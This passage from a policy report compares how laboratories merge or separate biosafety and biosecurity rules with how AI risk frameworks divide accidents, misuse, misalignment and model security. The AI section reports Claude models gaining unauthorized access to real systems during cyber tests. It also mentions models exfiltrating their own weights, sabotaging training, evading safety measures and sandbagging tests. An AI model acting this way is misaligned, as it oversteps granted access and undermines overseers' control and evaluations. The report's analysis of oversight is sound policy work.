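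Laboratories generally had gloves and locks, but were weaker on measures that involve staff, both for safety (vaccination) and for security (judging whether staff were trustworthy). This difference between equipment and people was clearer than any between safety and security, as security did not consistently lag. The reason may be that a laboratory can buy a lock quickly, whereas a vaccination or screening programme needs money every year, legal advice and the cooperation of staff. With so few organizations, the pattern would need to be checked elsewhere before being treated as a general finding.

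Good physical security may also give a false impression of how secure a laboratory is. Four of the university's laboratories earned full marks for physical security but no marks for their inventory of biological materials. They could keep strangers out, but they had no evidence of a working inventory that would show whether a colleague had taken something.

In Pakistan, Muhammad and colleagues reported average compliance of about 81 per cent on biosecurity, which they called a positive picture. That average covers only five questions. Laboratories averaged about 86 per cent on the four about restricted access, locked buildings, locked rooms and records of who may use them. The fifth was whether they checked that requests for material came from legitimate people and facilities, and only 60 per cent did. The survey had no questions on inventories or staff screening, so it measured protection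 against outsiders but not against dishonest employees.

### Uptake, cost and who certifies the certifiers

Few laboratories seem to have sought certification. In September 2026, Garbuglia and colleagues described the use of ISO 35001 as limited and wrote that several European countries had not widely adopted it. Two years earlier, Morris found that no containment laboratory in New Zealand had a certificate and that few abroad had tried to get one. Neither paper gives a count of certified organizations.

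Laboratories have little legal reason to seek certification. Garbuglia and colleagues write that it is generally not a condition for official authorization, though national licensing rules vary. A laboratory that already needs a government inspection would also have to pay for a certification audit, which its regulator may ignore.

The cost is also hard to predict. Morris names the investment in infrastructure and the commitment required from leaders as the main barriers. In Armenia, the laboratory's parent organization hesitated over the continuing cost of consumables and repeated audits before agreeing. Danelyan and Tumanyan don't give a total. American funding paid for part of the work, so the laboratory's own spending would understate what another applicant might need.

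Some applicants would have trouble finding a recognized auditor. A certifier such as Bureau Veritas audits the laboratory, and an accreditation body audits the certifier for competence and impartiality. Garbuglia and colleagues report that in some European countries no accredited body can carry out an ISO 35001 audit. Morris reports that only Indonesia had ISO 35001 on its list of certifiable standards in 2024, so the authorities in New Zealand would not have recognized a certificate. Her source is a personal communication, and her report seems to conflict with the Armenian laboratory's having obtained its certificate two years earlier. Both can be true if a company may issue certificates in a country whose accreditation body does not yet cover the standard, but a regulator would have less reason to trust such a certificate.

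Laboratories can also adopt only part of the standard. Morris writes, again from a personal communication, that some Australian laboratories already use selected clauses without seeking a certificate. This saves the audit fee and may bring much of the benefit, but a laboratory that chooses its own clauses might well leave out the awkward ones, such as internal audit.

Two proposals would have international bodies audit laboratories. Morris reports a suggestion that the International Experts Group of Biosafety and Biosecurity Regulators could audit them against ISO 35001. Garbuglia and colleagues want an independent body, modelled loosely on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would also examine buildings, laboratory activities and maintenance budgets. Either proposal could make certificates more credible in other countries. The independent body would cover more of what current auditors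 miss, but governments would have to agree to let foreign inspectors into some of their most sensitive laboratories.

### Whether certification reduces harm

None of the four studies of laboratories compared infections, spills or losses before and after adoption of a standard. Danelyan and Tumanyan reasonably expect their new procedures to reduce risk, but they measured only conformity with the standard.

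Measuring whether certification reduces harm would take a very large study. Suppose an uncertified laboratory has one infection every ten years and certification cuts the rate by 20 per cent. If researchers followed 100 certified and 100 uncertified laboratories for five years, they would expect 40 infections in the first group and 50 in the second, a difference that could easily arise by chance. If an uncertified laboratory had one theft every 1,000 years and certification cut that rate by 20 per cent too, the researchers would expect less than one theft in both groups together, and would have about a 40 per cent chance of seeing none.

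The nearest available evidence concerns OHSAS 18001, the occupational health and safety standard from which CEN borrowed many of its definitions. Ordinary workplace injuries are common enough to study. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) examined whether certified workplaces were safer, since the standard requires only certain processes and procedures. An earlier version, *Do Management System Standards Indicate Superior Performance?*, describes the data, which combined records from some of the world's largest certification companies with detailed injury figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

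Certified workplaces might have good safety records because certification makes them safer or because safer workplaces are more likely to seek it, and the researchers had to separate these two explanations. Suppose that typical workplaces have 5 injuries per 100 workers, that those about to seek certification already have only 4, and that certification reduces this to 3.2. Certification has then cut injuries by 20 per cent, but someone who compared certified workplaces with typical ones would conclude that it had cut them by 36 per cent.

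Both explanations were partly right. Bureau Veritas, in *Harvard study shows health safety management systems make safer workplace*, reports that certification attracted organizations that were already safer. BSI, the British standards body, reports that injuries and illnesses fell by 20 per cent at workplaces that adopted the standard, compared with similar uncertified ones, and that both minor and severe injuries declined. Both companies sell certification and so have an interest in publicizing the result, although the finding that certified organizations were already safer does less to promote their product.

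Other research is mixed. *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) studied 211 certified manufacturers listed on US stock markets and found that safety, sales growth, productivity and profitability improved after certification. The gains were larger in companies with more complex and more tightly coupled operations, where a problem in one step quickly affects the next. That may be encouraging for high-containment laboratories, which arguably fit this description, but the study covered only manufacturers. In Iran, by contrast, safety clearly improved at only one of three certified companies, and a comparison across six companies did not show fewer injuries in certified years.

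The American results give reason to expect some safety benefit from ISO 35001, because the two standards share much of their method, including hazard identification, training, internal audit and corrective action. The size of the benefit is uncertain even for safety. A worker notices a cut from a machine at once, but an infection may appear days later and look like one caught outside the laboratory. Morris notes that doctors seldom suspect work as the cause of an infectious disease unless they have a reason to. Workplace injury figures also leave out neighbours who fall ill after a release.

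The OHSAS evidence is of almost no use for judging security, because the standard isn't designed to prevent theft and the researchers counted injuries. Theft also differs from injury in that a thief can look for a way around a new lock, whereas a machine guard will probably go on preventing the same injury. Better records and regular audits might still help a laboratory notice a loss, but a fall in injuries can't show whether they do.

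A laboratory could test part of this by listing a nonexistent vial in its inventory, with top management's knowledge, and timing how long staff take to report the discrepancy. If staff at a certified laboratory reported it within a week and staff at a similar uncertified one took a year, that would be some evidence that the system improves detection, though it would show little about whether the system deters thieves.

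## Countries that merged the rules, countries that kept them apart, and what incident records show

National rules cover far more laboratories than ISO 35001 certification, which few have sought, and some governments also make laboratories report accidents and thefts. Canada regulates biosafety and biosecurity through one licence. The United States covers both in one programme but requires a separate written plan for each. Denmark and the United Kingdom give the two jobs to different authorities. The countries' incident records are the obvious place to check whether merging the rules prevents accidents or thefts.

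### One licence in Canada

The Public Health Agency of Canada licenses work with human pathogens and toxins under the Human Pathogens and Toxins Act. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,052 active licences in 2024. Of these, 975 were for Risk Group 2, which covers organisms that can make people ill but seldom seriously, and 71 were for the more dangerous Risk Group 3. Two were for Risk Group 4, the most dangerous, and four were for "security sensitive" agents, which someone might use as weapons.

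Licence holders must meet the Canadian Biosafety Standard, which also covers biosecurity. Each laboratory must write a biosafety manual and a biosecurity plan and name a biological safety officer, and staff who handle security-sensitive agents need a security clearance. The Agency inspects laboratories against the whole standard, so the same inspector can check both the safety cabinet and the lock on the freezer.

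Canada has therefore merged the regulator, the licence and the standard, but not all the paperwork inside the laboratory. Incident reporting is also merged, through one web portal with forms for exposures, non-exposures and other events. The Agency's staff check every report, and after an exposure the laboratory must send a second report on the causes and what it has changed.

### Three plans in the United States

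CDC and the US Department of Agriculture jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers a list of organisms and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or plants, including anthrax, Ebola virus and ricin. CDC regulates agents that threaten people, and the Department of Agriculture regulates those that threaten animals or plants. Some agents threaten both people and animals, and laboratories that hold these can choose which agency takes the lead. Each agency inspects for both biosafety and biosecurity, rather than one handling accidents and the other theft.

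The Federal Select Agent Program reported 230 registered organizations and 196 inspections for 2024. Inspectors visit a laboratory before it is registered, usually return when its registration is renewed every three years, and may arrive unannounced. In 2025 the programme issued 164 final inspection reports, taking an average of 19 working days for each.

The FBI checks the records of everyone who applies for access to the listed agents. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approved access. The programme refused 18 applicants that year, seven because of their immigration status and six because of a serious criminal conviction. Both reasons are legal categories, and a records check would not identify someone with a clean record who had become bitter after losing a promotion.

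US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require a registered laboratory to write three plans. The security plan must protect agents against unauthorized access, theft, loss or release (eCFR, *§ 121.11 Security*). The biosafety plan describes the hazards of each agent, the protective equipment and containment, and the methods for decontaminating waste. It must also prevent contamination where staff handle listed and unlisted organisms in the same room (eCFR, *§ 73.12 Biosafety*). The incident response plan covers theft, loss, release, inventory discrepancies, security breaches, workplace violence, fires, power cuts and storms (eCFR, *§ 73.14 Incident response*).

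The plans cover some of the same risks. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Plan Guidance*, the security plan has to guard against release as well as theft, and its risk assessment considers natural hazards as well as threats. Biosafety and biosecurity overlap mainly in the incident response plan, which must include evacuation, decontamination and site security. Whoever writes it has to work out how guards, firefighters and contaminated staff can move without getting in each other's way.

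Laboratories must test each of the three plans in a drill or exercise at least once a year, but the rules don't require a joint drill. A conflict like the one at the emergency exit could therefore go unnoticed unless someone chooses an incident response scenario that combines an accident with a break-in.

At each registered organization, one person, the Responsible Official, connects the plans. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Responsible Official Resource Manual* explains that this person must have authority over security, biosafety and incident response. An organization can have only one Responsible Official at a time, although an approved alternate steps in when that person is away, and the FBI checks the official like everyone else (Federal Select Agent Program). The official has more power than the biorisk management advisor in CEN's agreement, because the official acts on behalf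 of the organization instead of only advising it. The role raises the same doubt about whether one person can know enough about both infection and theft.

The American system has three plans, but a laboratory deals with one programme, one registration and one form for reporting a theft, loss or release. Canada and the United States both merged the administration of safety and security but left laboratories with separate documents for each.

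### Separate authorities in Denmark and the United Kingdom

In Denmark, the Centre for Biosecurity and Biopreparedness licenses and inspects laboratories that hold materials someone could use in a biological weapon. The Working Environment Authority enforces the rules that protect workers from infection. In the United Kingdom, the Health and Safety Executive regulates biosafety, while the police can inspect laboratory security and require improvements under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001.

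This arrangement lets each authority employ specialists. A police officer who advises on burglary all year probably knows more about locks than a biosafety inspector does. The drawback is that the laboratory has to notice when two authorities set different requirements for the same door.

How regulators divide their work matters little for some failures. Investigators linked Britain's 2007 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease to a damaged wastewater pipe at a high-containment site, and Garbuglia and colleagues count it among failures of infrastructure. Someone needed to inspect and repair the pipe, and it would have made little difference whether their employer also worked on preventing theft.

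Four countries are too few to rank by how far they merged their rules, and they differ in many other ways. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* (Zhang, 2026) names Denmark, the United States and Uganda as examples of national approaches to research that others could misuse, and notes that these approaches vary substantially in scope, legal authority and capacity.

### What Canadian laboratories reported

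Canadian laboratories submitted 185 incident reports in 2024. Of these, 102 concerned possible exposures, of which the Agency confirmed 71 and ruled out 31. The confirmed incidents affected 132 people, with one confirmed infection and two suspected ones. The rate was 67.5 confirmed incidents per 1,000 licences (71 incidents across 1,052 licences).

The exposure rate rose 78 per cent from 2022 to 2024 under the same Act. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2022* (Abalos, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023) reports 40 confirmed exposures in 2022, or 38 per 1,000 licences. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2023* (Nafees, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) reports 63 exposures affecting 85 people in 2023, or 61.5 per 1,000 licences.

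The higher rate in 2024 may not mean that laboratories became more dangerous. Tran and colleagues suggest that laboratories returned to normal work after the pandemic, and that webinars, courses and inspections had made staff more familiar with reporting. Reports also arrived sooner, with a median delay of five days. A regulator that persuades laboratories to report more can make its country look worse, even if safety has not changed. The 2024 rate was also not significantly above the 2016–2023 average of 55.5.

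Most exposures do not make anyone ill. From 2016 to 2024, incidents in Canada affected 1,058 people, and 96.6 per cent of them did not develop an infection (Tran, Abalos and colleagues, *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada*, 2026). About 36 people did, or four a year.

Canada's four a year is surprisingly high compared with the published literature. Garbuglia and colleagues cite a review that found 309 laboratory infections and escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021, or about 14 a year. The two counts are not quite comparable, since one incident can infect several people, but it seems unlikely that Canada accounts for more than a quarter of the world's cases. Most infections elsewhere are probably never published. Garbuglia and colleagues also think the true number is higher than the recorded one, because many places have no mandatory reporting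 and no penalty for failing to report.

Canada's annual reports concentrate on exposures, so they are mainly about biosafety. But Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues (2024), in *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins*, counted 355 confirmed non-exposures from 2016 to 2022, almost as many as the 361 confirmed exposures. Readers interested in biosecurity would want the annual reports to analyse non-exposures as closely as they analyse needle injuries.

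### What American laboratories reported

The US programme counts three kinds of event. A theft is the unauthorized taking of a listed agent, and a loss is a failure to account for one. A release is an event that exposes a worker to an agent or lets the agent past the primary containment barriers. The definition of release does not mention intent, so a deliberate release would be counted together with accidents such as a dropped tube.

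| Year | Thefts | Losses | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0 | 8 | 193 |
| 2024 | 0 | 9 | 273 |

The figures for 2018 come from a report by the Federal Select Agent Program (2022). Reporting was much rarer when the programme began. HHS and USDA, the two departments responsible for it, reported to Congress 83 thefts, losses and releases between February 2003 and December 2006, about 21 a year. The 2024 total is 13 times that yearly average. A growing readiness to report probably explains much of the difference, since American laboratories are unlikely to have become 13 times as accident-prone.

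No release in 2024 led to illness, but laboratories provided medical monitoring or treatment to 945 people, 876 of whom worked at places not registered with the programme. These places are mostly hospital, diagnostic and public health laboratories that find a dangerous organism in an ordinary sample. Staff may have worked with it on an open bench before they knew what it was. After identifying the organism, the laboratory must register, destroy the sample or transfer it to someone who is registered.

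The same thing seems to happen in Canada. Security-sensitive agents made up 18 of the 75 pathogens identified in the 2024 exposures, although only four licences were specifically for such agents. Tran and colleagues describe staff who examined cultures outside a safety cabinet without knowing they contained a more dangerous organism. A laboratory can't lock up an organism or screen the people who handle it before anyone knows it is there. Once a test identifies it, the laboratory has to secure the stock and look after anyone who has breathed it in, and a call to one regulator could start both.

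### Why the two accident rates can't be compared

Registered American organizations reported 83 of the 273 releases, a rate of 361 per 1,000 organizations and more than five times the Canadian rate. A supporter of a merged standard might cite this as proof that Canada's approach works better.

The comparison fails because the two countries count different things:

| | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|
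| Event | Confirmed exposure | Exposure, or escape past the primary barriers |
| Organisms | Risk Group 2 and above | Listed agents and toxins only |
| Denominator | 1,052 active licences | 230 registered organizations |
| Laboratories outside the system | Left out | Included: 190 of 273 releases |

Much of the gap comes from what is counted as an incident. In 2024, 41 registered American organizations provided health services after exposures. If each had one such incident, the rate would be 178 per 1,000 organizations, about half the earlier figure. That is still more than double Canada's rate, but all registered American organizations work with listed dangerous agents, whereas 93 per cent of Canadian licences are for Risk Group 2.

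Canada can also look worse because its figures include organisms that the American list leaves out. Its one confirmed infection in 2024 was with *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of skin infections. Of the two suspected infections, one was with the same bacterium and the other was with tuberculosis. Neither organism is on the American list, so none of the three infections would have appeared in the US programme's figures if they had happened in the United States.

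The denominators don't measure how much work laboratories do. A licence might cover two people who grow bacteria once a month or a large hospital laboratory that does so all day, and Tran and colleagues list the lack of data on workforce size as a limitation. Exposures per 1,000 hours of work with live organisms would be a better measure, but neither country publishes one in its annual report. The 190 releases at unregistered American laboratories have no denominator, because nobody knows how many such laboratories could have encountered a listed agent that year.

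Even within Canada, where everyone follows the same rules, some sectors report many more exposures per licence than others. From 2016 to 2023, government public health laboratories averaged 165 exposures per 1,000 licences, compared with 11.5 for private companies. Tran and colleagues warn that the public health figure is based on relatively few licences. But with a gap this wide, two countries could have quite different national rates simply because one has more public health laboratories.

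Suppose that in each of two countries, public laboratories have 150 exposures per 1,000 licences and companies have 10. If public laboratories hold 80 per cent of the licences in the first country and 20 per cent in the second, the national rates are 122 and 38. The first country looks about three times as dangerous, although a worker moving between similar laboratories in the two countries would face the same risk.

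Records like Canada's are much better for following one country over time. If exposures happen independently, a count of 71 is consistent with an underlying rate of about 53 to 85 per 1,000 licences. That range is narrow enough to detect whether a new rule cut the rate in half, provided people kept reporting as before. The safety half of a merged system can therefore be tested, in principle.

### What a record with no thefts proves

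The security half is much harder to test because the record contains no thefts. The true theft rate could still be high enough to alarm a government.

Suppose 1,000 laboratories report no thefts for five years, a total of 5,000 laboratory-years. If the average chance of a theft at one laboratory in one year is *p*, and thefts are independent, the chance of seeing none in the whole period is (1 − *p*)^5,000, which is very nearly e^(−5,000*p*).

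When *p* is tiny, a record of zero is what anyone would expect. As *p* grows, the zero becomes harder to explain as luck. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5 per cent:

- e^(−5,000*p*) = 0.05
- 5,000*p* = ln 20, or about 3
- *p* = 3/5,000 = 0.0006

The record therefore shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that the average rate was no higher than 0.0006 thefts a year for each laboratory. Among 1,000 laboratories, that would be at most 0.6 thefts a year, or one every 20 months. The true rate could be far lower, because this figure is an upper limit and not an estimate of how many thefts there were.

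A single year is even less informative. The 230 registered American organizations reported no thefts in 2024, so the upper bound is 3/230, or 0.013 thefts per organization, which is three thefts a year across all of them. Any country that reports no thefts in one year has the same national upper bound of three, whether it has 230 laboratories or 10,000.

The bound applies to the average, but thieves don't choose laboratories at random. A few sites with especially dangerous stocks could face a much higher risk than the rest, and a national total wouldn't show it.

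With numbers this small, a comparison between countries could easily mislead. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 laboratories. One has 0.6 thefts a year, the highest rate the example allows, and the other has better rules that halve that rate. Over ten years, the expected totals are six thefts and three, but there is about a one in five chance that the country with better rules would record at least as many thefts as the other.

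### Thefts that nobody notices

The calculation so far assumes that laboratories detect and report every theft. They almost certainly don't, because an inventory can miss the theft of living material. If laboratories detect only some thefts, the upper bound has to rise:

| Share of thefts detected (illustrative) | Upper bound for each laboratory, per year | Upper bound among 1,000 laboratories, per year |
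|---|---|---|
| All | 0.0006 | 0.6 |
| Half | 0.0012 | 1.2 |
| One in ten | 0.006 | 6 |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, and the American losses show how uncertain detection is. The laboratory found the missing agent in one of the nine losses in 2024, and the programme attributed the other eight to record-keeping errors, such as staff using up or destroying a vial without updating the inventory. The FBI found no link to a crime in any of the eight losses in 2018. These conclusions are probably right, because people forget to update records far more often than they steal pathogens, but investigators can't always distinguish a clerical mistake from a careful theft.

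Some material was never recorded. In 2024, the programme told the FBI about two cases in which someone found a listed agent that was outside the registered rooms or not listed in the inventory. Garbuglia and colleagues recount that in 2014, staff found boxes of vials in an unsecured US government storage facility in Bethesda. The vials dated from 1946 to 1964, and some contained smallpox virus. If somebody had taken one in 1980, no inventory would have shown a discrepancy, and no national total would include the theft.

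US rules require audits to help detect losses. After a theft or loss, laboratories must audit all the listed agents under the control of the same principal investigator. They must also audit a principal investigator's agents when that person arrives or leaves (eCFR). These audits can uncover an old loss, though it may be too late to learn who was responsible.

Better detection would also make a country's record look worse. If merging the rules led laboratories to reconcile their inventories more often, they would report more losses and perhaps the occasional theft. A country with poor inventories could go on reporting none. A rise in reported thefts soon after a merger would therefore be weak evidence that the merger had failed.

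### What the comparison supports

The laws are better evidence about what is practical than about what prevents harm. In Canada, one regulator licenses and inspects more than 1,000 activities for both biosafety and biosecurity. In the American programme, one office enforces separate plans, and one person in each laboratory has authority over all of them. Neither country has needed to combine the two subjects in one plan, which fits Sandia's advice to assess accidents and thefts separately and manage the controls together.

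The national figures don't show whether merging biosafety and biosecurity rules reduces accidents. Canada has no comparable figures from before its current rules, because reporting became mandatory when the Act and its regulations came into force. The difference between the Canadian and US figures could come from the organisms, the mix of hospitals and companies, reporting habits or the amount of work each laboratory does.

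Several other differences could affect theft. Every American with access to a listed agent has passed an FBI check, and the programme carries out nearly as many inspections a year as it has registered organizations. If thefts really are rare there, screening and inspection might be the reason, and a country could have both whether its rules are merged or separate. Thefts might also be rare because hardly anybody wants to steal pathogens.

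International scores don't show which approach works better either. Garbuglia and colleagues report that the Global Biolabs project gave Canada 18 out of 20 for biosafety and the United States 18 out of 18 for biosecurity. These scores don't establish that merged rules favour safety or that separate plans favour security. The project scored laws, training and planning, so a country can earn full marks without preventing any thefts, and Garbuglia and colleagues don't give Canada's biosecurity score or the American one for biosafety.

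Better evidence would come from a country that changed who regulates biosafety and biosecurity but kept the same definitions and reporting forms. Researchers could compare exposures per hour of work before and after the change. For security, they would do better to measure something more common than theft, such as how many vials an inspector fails to find or how long a laboratory takes to revoke access for someone who has left.

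## How AI risk frameworks divide accidents, misuse and security today

Much as governments did with laboratories, AI companies and their regulators must decide which risks to put under one set of rules and whom to put in charge. Their frameworks are hard to compare, partly because not all of them use "safety" and "security" the same way.

### Accidents, misalignment, misuse and model security

An accident is harm that no person intended, for example when a coding assistant misreads an instruction and deletes a customer's files. Some people count misalignment, in which an AI system pursues unintended ends, as a kind of accident because it can also do harm that nobody wanted. But unlike a misconfigured server, a misaligned system may look for a way around a precaution.

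AI misuse means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm, such as by getting a chatbot's help to make a weapon. Model security means protecting a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves) and the computer systems around them from theft and tampering.

One event can involve several of these categories. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames a misconfiguration in an outside tester's environment, which left internet access open although the instructions told Claude it had none. Besides a failure of operational security, Anthropic counts two alignment failures. Claude may have explained away evidence that the systems were real, and it was willing to do harm to finish its task. Nobody had stolen the model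 weights or meant to misuse the models, but Anthropic had switched off the safeguards against cyber misuse so that testers could see what the models could do.

### What officials mean by safety and security

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) follows ISO in defining a safe AI system as one that does not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment. This definition suits accidents better than deliberate harm. The British government used "safety" more broadly when it founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023. The institute studied misuse and loss of human control as well as ordinary faults.

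In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute continued to study misalignment, so its work changed less than the new name suggests. A few months later the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name that contains neither "safety" nor "security".

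"Security" in the British institute's name therefore mostly means protecting the public from people who misuse AI. Anthropic uses the word for preventing the theft, sabotage or manipulation of its models. It calls the prevention of dangerous use "safeguards", and uses "alignment" for ensuring that the models don't cause harm on their own. When the British and American institutes tested Anthropic's protections, Anthropic called them safeguards. Whether a company has merged safety and security depends on which meaning of "security" it uses.

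### ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, in December 2023. It has the same main clauses as ISO 35001, so a company that follows it adopts an AI policy, plans its controls, audits itself and has top management review the results. Designated managers must approve the plan for treating AI risks and accept any remaining risk. A company needs an outside audit only if it wants a certificate. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one.

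The standard requires two assessments. One covers risks to the organization's AI objectives. The other covers what a system could do to individuals, groups and society, both in its intended use and in "foreseeable misuse". In ISO's safety vocabulary, that phrase covers any unintended use that a supplier could predict from ordinary human behaviour. A nurse who pastes the wrong patient's notes into a diagnostic tool has misused it in this sense. The two assessments do not separate accidents from deliberate harm, so an assessor could consider only honest mistakes and overlook criminals.

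ISO/IEC 42001 suggests security as one possible objective, but the detailed requirements for protecting information are in a separate management system standard, ISO/IEC 27001. Anthropic (2026) has published plans, dating from October 2024, for an Executive Risk Council that would oversee its security programmes using an approach aligned with ISO/IEC 27001. Because the two standards have matching clauses, a company can audit its management systems for both together. It can also assign the systems to different departments, with one responsible for how models behave and the other for protecting them from theft.

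NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary and offers no certificate. Its four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) apply to all AI risks. Within them, NIST treats "safe" and "secure and resilient" as separate characteristics of a trustworthy system and expects an organization to evaluate each. Misuse falls mostly under "secure and resilient", along with attempts to poison training data or steal a model. Executive leadership takes responsibility for decisions about risk. NIST also recommends regular assessment by independent assessors or by internal experts who did not build the system, so a company can follow the framework without an outside assessment.

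NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI shows how easily the meanings can be confused. One of its 12 risks, "information security", includes both the possibility that customers could use a model to help them hack and the possibility that intruders could get at the company's model weights.

### The European Union's code of practice

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Developers of the most capable models can sign its Safety and Security chapter to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Loss of control includes misalignment, while the other three mainly involve people misusing a model.

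Signatories put all four risks through the same steps. They gather information, test the model, work out how harm could occur, estimate the risk and decide whether it is acceptable. The controls fall under separate commitments, one for safety mitigations, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, and another for security mitigations, which protect the model's weights. Sandia advised laboratories to do roughly the reverse, with separate assessments and joint controls.

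The division between safety and security is not strict. In its list of security measures, the Code counts both dishonest employees and models that might copy their own weights to an outside computer as insider threats. Signatories are to screen staff and run their models in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, whether a thief took the weights or the model sent them out itself.

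The Code asks companies to assign four kinds of responsibility, for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the process works, so no single officer signs off. METR (2025), a non-profit organization that evaluates AI models, has written a template that puts all this into one company document, with headings for outside assessors, incident response and "a healthy risk culture". Under the Code, independent evaluators must test the model unless an exception applies, such as when the model is similar to one already known to be safe. The company sends its report to the Commission's AI Office but does not need the office's approval to release the model.

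### From biosafety levels to AI Safety Levels

In September 2023, Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels. The four biosafety levels set increasingly strict containment, from basic practices for harmless organisms to sealed suits and airtight rooms for the most dangerous viruses. They are much older than the integrated biorisk system, and CEN chose not to base its agreement on them. Anthropic therefore took a scale for containing hazards from biology, but not CEN's shared risk assessment, committee or advisor.

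| | Biosafety levels | AI Safety Levels in 2023 | Anthropic's policy since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the levels grade | Containment of laboratory work | Models and the safeguards they need | Safeguards on existing models only |
| Basis for a decision | Risk assessment of an organism and the planned work | Tests of what a model can do | A written argument about the risk |
| If safeguards are inadequate | Work should not start | Anthropic pauses | Anthropic commits to delay only in certain competitive situations |
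| Theft | Mostly a separate subject | Part of each level | Part of the argument about misuse and insiders |

The idea that carried over best was to set stricter controls for greater dangers and to decide on them in advance. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. However, a developer has to train a model before finding out what it can do, whereas a laboratory usually knows which virus it has ordered.

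Anthropic changed the scheme several times. In October 2024 it stopped applying the levels to models and used them only for groups of safeguards. The third level then had a security standard against theft of a model's weights and a deployment standard against misuse by customers. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by the security standard. It reasoned that few employees could steal the weights. It also thought a would-be bioweapon maker was more likely to get help through a jailbreak, which is a way of talking a model out of its restrictions, than through stolen weights.

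The February 2026 rewrite no longer uses the levels to plan for future models, though Anthropic still uses the old labels for protections already in place. Anthropic had found lists of controls "overly rigid" and now asks what argument a developer should make about the risk, and which people or systems that argument should cover. CEN's performance-based requirements had taken a similar approach.

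### One policy and several threats at Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 8, 2026) has thresholds for four things: help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. For the two weapons thresholds, Anthropic says a developer should argue that neither use of the product nor theft of the model's weights will make a catastrophe significantly more likely, so a single argument covers both misuse and model security. A separate argument covers misalignment, including whether an AI system could sabotage things such as the training of its successors.

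A developer that reaches the threshold for automated research should show that outside users, thieves, its own employees and its models are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical development work and search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves". It would look for dishonest employees and misaligned models in the same records, whereas a laboratory that screens its technicians and monitors its freezers has a separate programme for each.

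Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that analyses each threat separately and then gives an overall assessment. The August *Risk Report* (2026) has a long chapter on misalignment, which covers model weight security alongside sandboxing. Both can stop a model from escaping, and weight security also protects the model from theft.

Readers of a combined report may not pay equal attention to every part. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says most coverage of Anthropic's report focused on its rating of the risk from misalignment, which had risen from "very low" to "low". The report also disclosed that the filters against help with biological weapons had not covered the 133 million contractor chats from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web considered this the most serious failure in the document, and reporters who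 covered only misalignment missed it.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and what the company may then develop or release. The officer also oversees the policy's implementation and receives reports of violations, so the officer has more formal power than the advisor in CEN's agreement. But the policy does not require the officer to be independent of the people who build the models, whereas CEN's advisor must be independent of the research. The chief executive's role in these decisions is also a difficulty, because Anthropic recommends that developers with very advanced models restrict what even the chief executive can do with them.

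If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that competitors pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must also approve the report. Staff can report violations anonymously, and if the complaint is about the officer, at least one board member must be able to receive it.

About once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, much as a certification auditor does in a laboratory. An external review of a Risk Report's substance is required only if the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version omits important information, or if the Trust asks for one. Outsiders can still comment when no review is required. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that METR questioned the Risk Report's methods but agreed that the risk was low.

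Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework, because it handles legal requirements such as California's in documents separate from the policy (Anthropic, 2026). Mowshowitz relays critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that this second framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on the models Anthropic uses internally. An employee may need to know which document applies before deciding whether anyone has broken a rule.

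### OpenAI's capability categories

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is organized around three kinds of model capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to The Decoder, a model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, while one with "Critical" capability needs them during development.

The category determines which dangers OpenAI has to guard against. According to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, High biological or chemical capability triggers security controls and, for outside release, safeguards against misuse. Only the cyber category triggers safeguards against misalignment, so a model with High biological capability but modest hacking skills would not have triggered them. The link to cyber makes some sense, since a model that can break into computers could do great damage if it ignored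 its instructions. OpenAI put other abilities, such as evading safety measures or deliberately doing badly in tests, in a second group for research because it did not yet know how to evaluate them well.

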